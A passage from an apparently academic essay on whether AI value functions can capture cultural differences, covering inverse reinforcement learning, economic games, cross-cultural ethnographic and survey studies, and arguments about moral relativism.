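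The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people trade or work for wages, and by how much they gain from cooperating with people outside the family. Players tended to be more generous in societies that ranked higher on either list. Machiguenga families are almost entirely self-sufficient, for example, while people in the Indonesian village of Lamalera, where offers were very high, depend on whales, which they hunt in large groups. But 15 societies are too few to establish that markets make people generous, and people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade.

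Henrich and colleagues found that differences between societies accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. As in surveys, most of the variation was among members of the same society, and players' sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not explain it.

The offers are less clear as evidence of values. According to *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, some economists first saw such results as irrational behaviour. Researchers soon read them as evidence that people care about others, and now use the games to measure how much they care. But a proposer may offer half because she thinks it fair, or because she fears that the other player will refuse.

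To separate these motives, Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most, given what responders in the same society accepted. Average offers were higher than this in every society where they could do the calculation, but clearly higher in only about half. Ordinary dislike of risk could not plausibly explain this, because Shona proposers in Zimbabwe would have had to be as happy with a certain 4 cents as with an even chance of 9 dollars. The offers did make sense if proposers were very pessimistic and expected responders to reject any offer they might conceivably reject.

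In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse. The Orma, Hadza and Tsimane gave 31, 20 and 32 per cent of the stake in this game, or 60 to 86 per cent of what they offered in the ultimatum game. Fear of refusal could therefore explain some of their generosity, but not most of it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

When people make a series of decisions, each affecting the next, researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent a reward function, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program observes the actions and infers the reward function.

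Researchers start by describing the situation as a set of states, such as "holding an onion, next to the stove". They list the actions possible in each state and how likely each action is to lead to each of the other states. The program starts with a guess at the reward function and works out how an agent with that function would behave. It compares this behaviour with what people did, adjusts the function to reduce the difference, and repeats these steps until the predicted and observed behaviour match closely.

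Most versions treat people as noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better action but sometimes don't, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For a choice between sharing an onion and cooking with it, the usual formula is

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q_share − Q_cook))

Each Q is the reward an action brings now plus the reward the person can expect later as a result. If someone shares one time in four, the program infers that her Q for sharing is about 1.1 lower than her Q for cooking. A similar formula underlies the reward models that developers train on people's ratings of chatbot answers.

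A program could copy what people do, but a reward function inferred from their behaviour may also predict how they would act in a situation where nobody has observed them. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers' preferences are relatively easy to infer because the map shows most of the options and travellers usually want to reach their destination.

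### Two groups in one kitchen

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Culturally-attuned AI* to learn reward functions from two groups. They recruited 300 US residents online, 190 of whom described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected Latino participants to be more collectivist and therefore more helpful.

Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in adjoining kitchens make onion soup. Each soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right must walk much further to get them. The left-hand cook can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this leaves less time to cook. Participants played three one-minute rounds with a partner they did not know was a computer program.

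In Round 1 participants had the easy kitchen, and their partner, a program, called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. In Round 2 participants had the harder kitchen, and the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Everyone returned to the easy kitchen for Round 3. Those who had received help shared about twice as much as in Round 1, while the others shared about as much as before.

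The researchers then extracted 2,958 short episodes from Round 1, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the player put the onion on the bridge. The researchers trained one reward function on the Latino participants' episodes and another on the White participants'. Both functions gave a high value to having onions in one's own pot. On a scale where that was worth 1, the other cook's having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino participants' function and 0.08 in the White participants'.

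To test transfer, the researchers then changed the kitchen layout in six ways, making it easier or harder to help. In all six, the function learned from Latino participants assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the other function did. The researchers also built a game about money, in which an agent with a good salary can donate to a poorer one. They manually translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". The agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often.

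These tests show that the learned numbers carry over to a new task, but not that they predict what people would do in that task. An agent that gets 0.27 whenever the other has money will naturally donate more than one that gets 0.08. Oliveira and colleagues accept that they still need to find out whether Latino and White people differ in the donation game.

### Ethnicity, gender and a minute of help

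The 0.27 and 0.08 are probably not the values of two cultures. The study counted anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there as "Latino", and all its participants lived in the United States. Patten holds that people share a culture if they share a distinct upbringing, but the study does not report how its participants grew up.

The difference between the groups was also small compared with the differences within them. The published averages and standard deviations imply that ethnicity accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in Round 1, the only round in which the groups differed significantly. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent.

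Gender could account for part of the difference. The earlier version reports that men shared more than women, and that this effect was twice as large as the ethnic one. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White ones. If men shared 0.2 more onions per soup than women, the difference in gender mix alone would produce a gap of about 0.05, half the gap the researchers found. After controlling for gender, Oliveira and colleagues still found that Latino participants shared significantly more. But they don't describe adjusting for gender in the episodes they used to train the reward functions, so a function labelled "Latino" may partly reflect the higher proportion of men.

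Each function also summarises a group's average behaviour, which, like a country's average survey score, may not describe any of its members. The measure of sharing divides onions shared by soups delivered, so a slow cook who shares one onion scores higher than a fast cook who does the same.

The effect of being helped is another reason for caution. If a minute of help can double how much people share, their behaviour in Round 1 may partly reflect what they expected from strangers, as well as how much they cared about them. A reward function trained on the same players' behaviour in Round 3 would probably differ.

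Oliveira and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and discuss several limits. It covered two groups and one kind of behaviour, in a simple game with one clearly generous option. The researchers chose the features by hand and did not ask participants what they believed or intended. They paid everyone a flat fee, so nobody lost money by helping. They also cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A function learned from one framing might therefore fail in the other.

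### Different values, same behaviour

Even unlimited data on how people play in this kitchen would not settle what they value. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each either share an onion or keep it. Whoever shares loses cooking time worth 2. Ana values the other player having an onion at 3. Ben does not care about that, but if somebody sees him keep an onion, their disapproval is worth −3 to him. The noisily rational formula gives each player's chance of sharing.

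| | Value of sharing | Value of keeping | Chance of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, watched | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Ben, watched | −2 | −3 | 73% |
| Ana, unwatched | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Ben, unwatched | −2 | 0 | 12% |

Someone who only sees Ana and Ben in company could record a million choices without learning which is which, because any mixture of the two motives that adds up to 3 would fit equally well. A town full of Anas and a town full of Bens would look equally generous in public, though the Anas value sharing and the Bens follow a norm of sharing. An agent that learned Ana's reward function from Ben's public behaviour would keep sharing in private, where Ben would mostly stop.

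There is also a general mathematical reason why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Take any reward function r and give each state an arbitrary number h. The new function

r′ = r + β × (expected h of the next state) − (h of the current state)

leads to exactly the same choices, where β is how much the person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Suppose β is 1 and h is 5 when a cook is holding an onion and 0 otherwise. Picking up an onion then earns a bonus of 5 and putting it down costs 5, wherever the cook puts it. As long as she puts down every onion she picks up, the two cancel out and she has no reason to play differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that data from one environment can't remove this ambiguity, however rich they are.

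Rawat and Rust point out that the functions can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. In a kitchen where onions sometimes vanish from a cook's hands, an agent with the altered function would get a reward of 5 each time it picked up an onion and lose nothing when the onion vanished, so it might give up cooking and keep picking up onions.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by allowing only a few features in the reward function. But if people act on a motive that those features leave out, the program may attribute their behaviour to a feature that is included. The features in the Overcooked study included who had an onion but not whether the partner had just called for help, so a wish to stop the calls could have looked like a wish for the partner to have onions.

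### Different mistakes, different values

The inferred values also depend on what the observer assumes about people's mistakes. Someone who shares one time in four seems to value sharing less than cooking, by 1.1 on the earlier formula. But if she overlooks half of the calls for help, and never shares when she overlooks one, then she shares half the time when she notices, which means she values the two equally. Two groups with the same values could therefore share at different rates because one had played more video games and found it easier to watch the other kitchen.

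*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if we may assume whatever we like about how people turn values into actions. A woman who shares may value sharing and be good at getting what she values, or she may hate sharing and always do the opposite of what would satisfy her. The second explanation is implausible, but it fits her behaviour equally well. It is also about as simple as the first, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, so we can't reject it by preferring simpler explanations.

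Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer people's values, observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, which observation alone cannot provide. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on who is being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers from different cultures might therefore infer different values from watching the same people.

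Less extreme errors about how people choose can also seriously distort the values inferred from their behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known rewards and various biases. Treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour. But when the researchers modelled the bias correctly, they could often infer more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. In one example, a far-sighted driver stays in lane whatever speed she prefers, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes to go fast. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the researchers got its strength wrong.

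*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that researchers can never realistically remove all such ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### What more environments can repair

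We could tell Ana and Ben apart by watching them in private as well as in public. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions under which data from two or more environments determine the reward function, apart from a constant that affects no choice. Roughly, the consequences of actions must differ sufficiently between environments, or the people observed must differ in how much they care about the future. Data that don't meet these conditions may still be enough to predict behaviour in a particular new environment.

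Researchers cannot infer some values from behaviour, however many environments they observe, because those values concern things that nobody's actions can change. Farmers may enjoy rainy years for their own sake, not just for the crops. Their choices cannot reveal this because those choices do not affect whether it rains.

A suitable second environment can also be hard to find. The dictator game removed the threat of refusal, but the experimenters still knew what each player gave, so a player like Ben might have kept sharing. Adding more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the perverse woman would do the opposite of what she wants in all of them.

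The results of Rolland and colleagues also require that everyone observed has the same reward function and acts on it optimally, apart from some deliberate variety. Researchers comparing cultures can't use one society as the second environment for another, because they are trying to find out whether the two societies have the same values. They need to observe the same people in several situations and hope that moving between those situations doesn't change what those people value.

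## Which values are shared across cultures and which differ

Two societies may handle the same situation differently because they hold different values, because they weight the same values differently, or because they apply the same values and weights under different beliefs and circumstances. People tend to call any of these a difference in values, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

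### Frail parents in two towns

In the imaginary town of Northtown, adults take in their frail parents, while in Southtown they pay for a care home. Suppose people in both towns care about their parents' wellbeing and their own freedom. Living with the family scores 8 for wellbeing and 3 for freedom, and a care home scores 5 for wellbeing and 8 for freedom. There are at least three possible explanations for the two customs.

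- **Different values.** Both towns give wellbeing a weight of 0.4 and freedom 0.6, but people in Northtown also think it good in itself to live with one's parents, which adds 4 points to the family home.
- **Different weights.** Northtown weights wellbeing and freedom at 0.7 and 0.3, and Southtown at 0.4 and 0.6.
- **Different circumstances.** Both towns use 0.7 and 0.3, but Southtown's care homes have better nurses and score 8 for wellbeing.

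| Explanation | Northtown, family home | Northtown, care home | Southtown, family home | Southtown, care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Different weights | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Different circumstances | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Counting where old people live isn't enough to tell which row is right. Visiting the care homes would show whether circumstances differ. To tell a difference in values from a difference in weights, someone could open a home with better nurses in Northtown, which would score 8.0 under either explanation. Families who only put more weight on wellbeing would start to use it, because keeping a parent at home is worth only 6.5 to them, but families who value living together for its own sake would not.

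Beliefs can have the same effect as circumstances. Philosophers often discuss a people who kill their parents while the parents are still healthy, because they believe that the dead forever keep the bodies they died in. Such people may love their parents as much as anyone in Northtown does.

Whether two cultures have different values or give the same values different weights is partly a matter of wording. We can say that Southtown lacks the value of living with one's parents, or that it gives this value a weight of zero. We can also group living together and paying for good nurses as "care for parents" and say that both towns value it.

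### Whether any disagreement is fundamental

Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would survive when both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned well. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for one among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. He reported that Hopi children tied strings to captured birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often broke their legs and died, and that adults mostly didn't object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, for example that birds feel no pain, and found none. He concluded, with some caution, that the Hopi and most white Americans differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering.

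According to Kelly and De Block (2022), in *Culture and Cognitive Science*, researchers often argue for the influence of culture by ruling out other explanations for a difference between groups and attributing what remains to culture. The weakness of this method is that they may have overlooked an explanation.

Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubted that anyone had shown a fundamental disagreement between cultures. We can't know that Brandt and the Hopi were judging the same act unless we know what the game with the birds meant to the Hopi, which an outsider can easily misunderstand. She also objected to attributing a single moral view to a whole people, whose members argue with one another. These are good reasons for caution, but they apply equally to claims that two cultures agree.

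John Doris and Alexandra Plakias thought in 2008 that there was better evidence in work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. In one experiment, employers across the United States received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man. The victim had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West answered more sympathetically than those in the North. A similar letter about a car theft produced no such difference, so the sympathy didn't come from a general leniency towards criminals.

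All these employers lived in one country and read the same letter in their own language, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation than in Brandt's case. But a southern employer may believe that a man who walks away from such a challenge will be bullied for years, and a northern one may not. Their disagreement would then be about consequences. A sceptic can always suggest another hidden belief, so perhaps no case could convince everybody. It seems more sensible to ask how plausible the hidden belief is, and this one is fairly plausible. Whether a fundamental disagreement would support moral relativism is a separate question.

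### Seven kinds of cooperation

The best-known recent evidence for shared values comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that, if the theory is right, people everywhere will consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

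To test this, they used a large archive of ethnographies, the Human Relations Area Files, and a sample of 60 societies chosen to represent all regions of the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest of which dates from 1704. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the others had judged relevant. This reader's decisions matched theirs 87 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything.

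The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admire a man who steals openly, because it shows he isn't afraid of others. Seven other passages about Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

No society had only evidence against the seven values, but few had evidence for all of them. The average society had evidence for 4.4. Evidence for fairness appeared in only nine societies, partly because the researchers counted dividing something in dispute but not ordinary sharing. Societies with more text in the archive tended to have evidence for more of the values, so a value may be missing only because no ethnographer wrote about it.

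This is strong evidence that there are limits to what a society will admire. If even a few of the 60 societies saw betraying one's family or group as a virtue, the researchers would probably have found it.

### What broad labels hide

The agreement is less impressive given how much each label covers. The coding instructions for "reciprocity" include both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that admires revenge would count as agreeing with one that admires forgiveness. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own other people. A slaveholding society and one that abhors slavery could therefore both count as respecting property. Caring for a frail relative is an example under "family", so Northtown and Southtown would both qualify, whichever row of the table is true.

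Some labels also nearly guarantee the result. Under the coding instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and it would be hard to write an ethnography in English without such phrases.

In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong suggested that "cooperation" may be too broad to settle which forms of it suit which conditions. He also pointed to conflicts between the shared values. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both presumably valued family and property, but they disagreed about which comes first, even though they belonged to the same tradition.

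Curry and colleagues expected such differences. They recorded only whether a value was present, not how important it was, but they had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group and others the group before family, and some put the duty of revenge above everything while others gave it up to keep the peace. The researchers' theory predicts that people will give most weight to the kinds of cooperation they most depend on. If so, different circumstances produce different weights, and two of the stories about Northtown and Southtown could both be true.

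The study also provides little evidence about values outside its list. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which other psychologists connect with a moral concern for purity. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, gave the examples of sex and the treatment of corpses. Curry and colleagues replied that a corpse can endanger other people's health, so disposing of it properly is a kind of cooperation. They may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if so much can be redescribed as cooperation.

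### From 60 societies to 256

Coding paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer program in *Moral universals*. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness. The program calculated what share of the words in each paragraph came from each list. It covered 9,653 paragraphs on 256 societies, including the original 60.

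The table shows the percentage of societies in which readers or the program detected each value.

| Value | Readers, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The program raised many false alarms. For example, it flagged 579 paragraphs about the original 60 societies as expressing family values, but human readers had found such values in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overestimates by about as much in the other 196 societies, which would make the true figures there similar to those for the original 60. The columns for bravery aren't strictly comparable, because the program also counted generosity.

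A more basic problem is that the program gives a sentence condemning family loyalty the same score as one commending it. Without the earlier finding that people nearly always approve of these behaviours, the new results would show only that ethnographers write about family, property and courage wherever they work. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns more generally that databases coded from ethnographies suffer from missing information, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories.

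The passages the researchers read themselves are more informative. Among the Garifuna of Central America, parents must support their children, and grown children must later help support their parents. In a Palestinian village, disobeying one's parents was a sin. These are versions of the same duty, but the Garifuna version seems to be about support and the Palestinian one partly about obedience.

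Other passages look like exceptions. An ethnographer of the !Kung of southern Africa wrote that they attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of aggressive masculinity; their heroes are healers. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal. Alfano and colleagues treat such cases mainly as one shared value overriding another, as when courage outweighs respect for property. This explains the cattle raids quite well. The !Kung are harder to explain this way because they apparently didn't prize bravery in battle at all, though they may just have had little use for warriors.

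### Whom a driverless car should spare

Ethnographers rarely report how much of one value people would give up for another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked about this directly through an online game. Players saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing somebody, and chose who should die. The scenarios differed in nine factors, including the age, sex, number and social status of the victims, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

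The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, averaged over the scenarios' other features. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed with sex, age, education, income, politics or religion.

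The researchers then used a clustering program to sort the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three groups. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Should self driving cars have ethics* describes the Southern cluster as Latin America plus France, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Players in the Southern cluster had a much stronger preference for sparing the young than those in the Eastern cluster, and the weakest preference of the three groups for sparing humans over pets.

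Every player of the game knows exactly who will die, so differences in circumstances explain less here than they do in Northtown and Southtown. They may still explain something, since a player from a city without safe crossings may be more forgiving of jaywalkers. But the clusters differ mainly in how strongly people prefer to spare the young or to spare humans, which suggests that they give different weights to shared values.

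The clusters alone are weak evidence that countries fall into real groups, because a clustering program will find groups even among countries that are nearly alike. Awad and colleagues also put all nine preferences on a common scale before clustering, which makes small differences between countries count as much as large ones. The clusters' rough match with geography and the Inglehart-Welzel map is better evidence. The players had also chosen to visit a website about driverless cars, so they were hardly typical of their countries, and some countries had barely a hundred players.

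### Accidents and intentions

People can agree that theft is bad and still disagree about whom to blame for it. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz et al., 2016) tested psychologists' long-held assumption that people everywhere judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accident. Its 322 participants came from eight small communities of foragers, herders or gardeners, and from Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

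Participants heard short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. Versions of the stories differed in whether the person acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether they had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether it deserved punishment and what others would think of the person.

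Overall, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were five times as high for deliberate acts as for accidents. If an accident had a 50 per cent chance of getting the harsher rating, a deliberate act would have about an 83 per cent chance. The effect of intent was largest for theft, where the odds rose twentyfold, and smallest for the food taboo. It also varied greatly between places, and was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent made no significant difference overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

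People in virtually all ten societies judged someone who hit another person much less harshly if he did it in self-defence, or to reach a bucket of water and put out a fire. No society excused a man for hitting someone on the grounds that he sincerely believed it was right.

In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that "bad person" or "on purpose" means the same in all ten places. He pointed out that Yasawans had judged all the acts mildly and about equally, and suspected that they thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, and Yasawans think it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a neighbour. H. Clark Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories.

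That is a large concession, because the study then can't separate different values from different understandings of the same story. But Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation. Yasawans used the same scale to excuse self-defence, so they were willing to treat some acts as worse than others. Intent might also matter less because Yasawa is in a region where, in some situations, people consider it wrong to speculate about what is in another person's mind. A Yasawan may care about intentions in principle but think that nobody should presume to judge them.

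### Forty years of diverging answers

Many social scientists expected cultures to become more alike as countries grew richer and traded more. The World Values Survey is a good test of this because it included the same 40 questions about values in all seven of its rounds between 1981 and 2022. It covers 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that took part more than once.

Country averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The biggest changes were on questions about personal freedom and obedience. From the first round to the last, the spread of country averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest survey rounds, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per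 cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Much of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but wealth alone doesn't explain it. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

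Countries in the same region have become more alike. Rich countries still tend to resemble other rich countries, but geographical closeness predicts similar answers about twice as well as it did in the first round. The divergence has also slowed. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, answers were further from the worldwide middle in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move significantly further in the 2010s.

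A different set of questions might have produced different results from these 40. Many of the questions also have respondents judge a practice, so the answers reflect their circumstances as well as their values. Two people may care equally about children and about the security of women, yet disagree on divorce because only one of them lives where a divorced woman can easily earn a living. Some of the apparent divergence in values may therefore be a difference in how divorce, or obedience, affects people's lives.

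### One value function or many

Whether each culture would need its own value function depends partly on what the function scores. If it scores practices, such as keeping a frail parent at home, Northtown and Southtown need different functions, whatever the reason their practices differ. If it scores what people hope to get from those practices, one function can work for both towns when only their circumstances differ. It would rank the care home higher in one town and the family home higher in the other.

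Curry's seven values, and the preferences for sparing humans and saving more lives in the driverless-car game, make it plausible that every culture's function would contain much the same items, as long as those items are broad. But a function has to assign numbers to specific options such as forgiving and taking revenge, and "reciprocity" is too broad to settle which to choose. Once the items are specific enough to guide a choice, their weights differ between societies, and an item may be missing altogether, as the warrior's courage may be among the !Kung.

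But such a function would not necessarily represent a culture. People within a country usually differ from one another more than countries do, so a national set of weights would misrepresent many of the people it covers. The function would also have to specify a date, because values change. On the importance of children's obedience, Australians in their first survey were closer to Pakistanis in theirs than to Australians now.

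## Whether one culture can be better than another

If cultures share many values but weight them differently, anyone who ranks cultures has to choose a set of weights, and most cultures will score fairly well by their own weights. In the mid-twentieth century, many American anthropologists concluded that nobody should rank cultures.

### From upbringing to tolerance

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, a student of Boas, wrote a statement criticising the plan. He asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. The American Anthropological Association published the statement in its journal. Its members never voted on it (Englund 2016, *Human rights*), but it came to stand for the profession's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of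 Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the statement declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

Herskovits started from enculturation, the process by which people absorb values, feelings and habits as they grow up. Brown (2008), in *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, quotes several of his later writings, which suggest an argument like this:

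1. People learn their moral standards from the culture they grow up in.
2. They use those standards to interpret and judge what they see of other cultures.
3. Nobody, therefore, judges cultures from a neutral position.
4. A judgment that one culture is better than another therefore has no authority outside the judge's own culture.
5. People should therefore tolerate the practices of other cultures.

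Even if nobody can judge cultures from a neutral position, it doesn't follow that their judgments have no authority outside their own culture. Children in Peru and Norway learn arithmetic from different adults, but the sums they learn are valid in both countries. A relativist can answer that we can check sums by counting pebbles, but have no similar way to check moral judgments. That may be right, but it is a further claim about morality and doesn't follow from how people learn it.

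The last step, from relativism to tolerance, is worse because tolerance is itself a value. If moral judgments have no authority outside the culture that makes them, neither does "people should tolerate other cultures", and a culture that prized conquest could ignore it. Bernard Williams (1972), in *Interlude*, thought this form of relativism was perhaps the most absurd view produced even by moral philosophers. Its proponents define "right" as "right for a given society", but then say it is wrong for anyone to interfere with other societies.

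Williams asked what a person should do when confronted with a human sacrifice, as Cortés's soldiers were in Mexico. The Spaniards may have had no business being there, but a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody need not stand aside just because he is trespassing. Williams accepted that many societies have interfered when they shouldn't have, often more brutally than the people they were trying to stop. He argued only that the nature of morality doesn't rule out all interference.

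In 1984, David Wong tried to repair the argument from relativism to tolerance by adding a moral premise, that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If a country restricts its press for the good of the community, and the right to free speech has no authority there, outsiders could not give its people a reason they would have to accept, so they should leave the country alone. This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the added premise, and a society that rejects the premise is free to be intolerant. In *Relativism and the Search for Human Rights*, Renteln concludes that the main insight of relativism is enculturation, not tolerance, and that relativists can criticise other people's morals.

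Englund thinks critics have been unfair to Herskovits, who was also writing about power. The 1947 statement pointed out that slave owners had written some of the earlier declarations of rights, and that colonised peoples had reason to doubt their rulers' claims to love freedom. It even said that people overlooked a "hard core of similarities" between cultures. The points about slavery and colonial rule are good reasons, even for someone who isn't a relativist, to ask who wrote a supposedly universal standard and who gains from it.

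The Association later took almost the opposite position. In the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which its members did vote for, it accepted a duty to protest whenever a culture or society denies people the chance to realise their "capacity for culture". The declaration takes the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a baseline and adds collective rights and a right to a clean environment. Brown credits much of this change to feminist anthropologists, who from the 1970s described conflicts of interest between men and women even in small societies. On this view, tolerating a society's customs could mean taking the men's side. Governments that violated human rights had also begun to defend themselves with relativist arguments.

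The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* goes further in one respect by holding that laws only acknowledge rights people already have. But it also holds that no jurisdiction should impose on another its own interpretation of how to protect these rights. It is hard to see how both can be true. If a government interprets freedom of opinion as freedom to agree with the government, other people must either reject that interpretation or give up on the right.

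### Relativism without a duty to tolerate

In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) distinguishes two doctrines that Herskovits conflates in his argument. Normative relativism is the view that we must not judge or interfere with people whose morality differs from ours. Metaethical relativism is only the view that no single morality is true or most justified. On a common version of metaethical relativism, "X is a better culture than Y" may be true by X's standards and false by Y's, much as an act may be legal in one country and illegal in another. A culture need not be the best even by its own standards, because people sometimes decide that foreigners handle some things better.

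Metaethical relativists have to say which group's standards apply to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose religion and nation hold opposite views on abortion. Such cases will be common if, as Patten argues, membership of a culture is a matter of degree. Dissidents are also a problem, because if a society's basic standards determine what is right there, anyone who rejects those standards is wrong by definition. Relativists can reply that Americans who turned against slavery were working out what their existing principles implied. This is plausible for the United States, but on this view a society whose principles supported slavery could not improve by abolishing it.

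Williams himself later defended a limited "relativism of distance". He distinguished real confrontations, in which we could adopt the other outlook without losing our grip on reality, from notional ones, in which we could not. Nobody today could live as a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. He thought these judgments were appropriate in real confrontations, such as those between neighbouring countries now. Critics ask why being unable to adopt an outlook should stop us from thinking it unjust. It also seems odd to exempt a way of life from criticism merely because it has died out.

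In *Trying Out One's New Sword* (1981), the English philosopher Mary Midgley used the samurai to argue against what she called moral isolationism, the view that we can never understand another culture well enough to judge it. She reports that classical Japanese has a word for testing a new sword on a chance passer-by. The sword had to cut through a person from the shoulder to the opposite side in one stroke, or the warrior might disgrace himself in battle.

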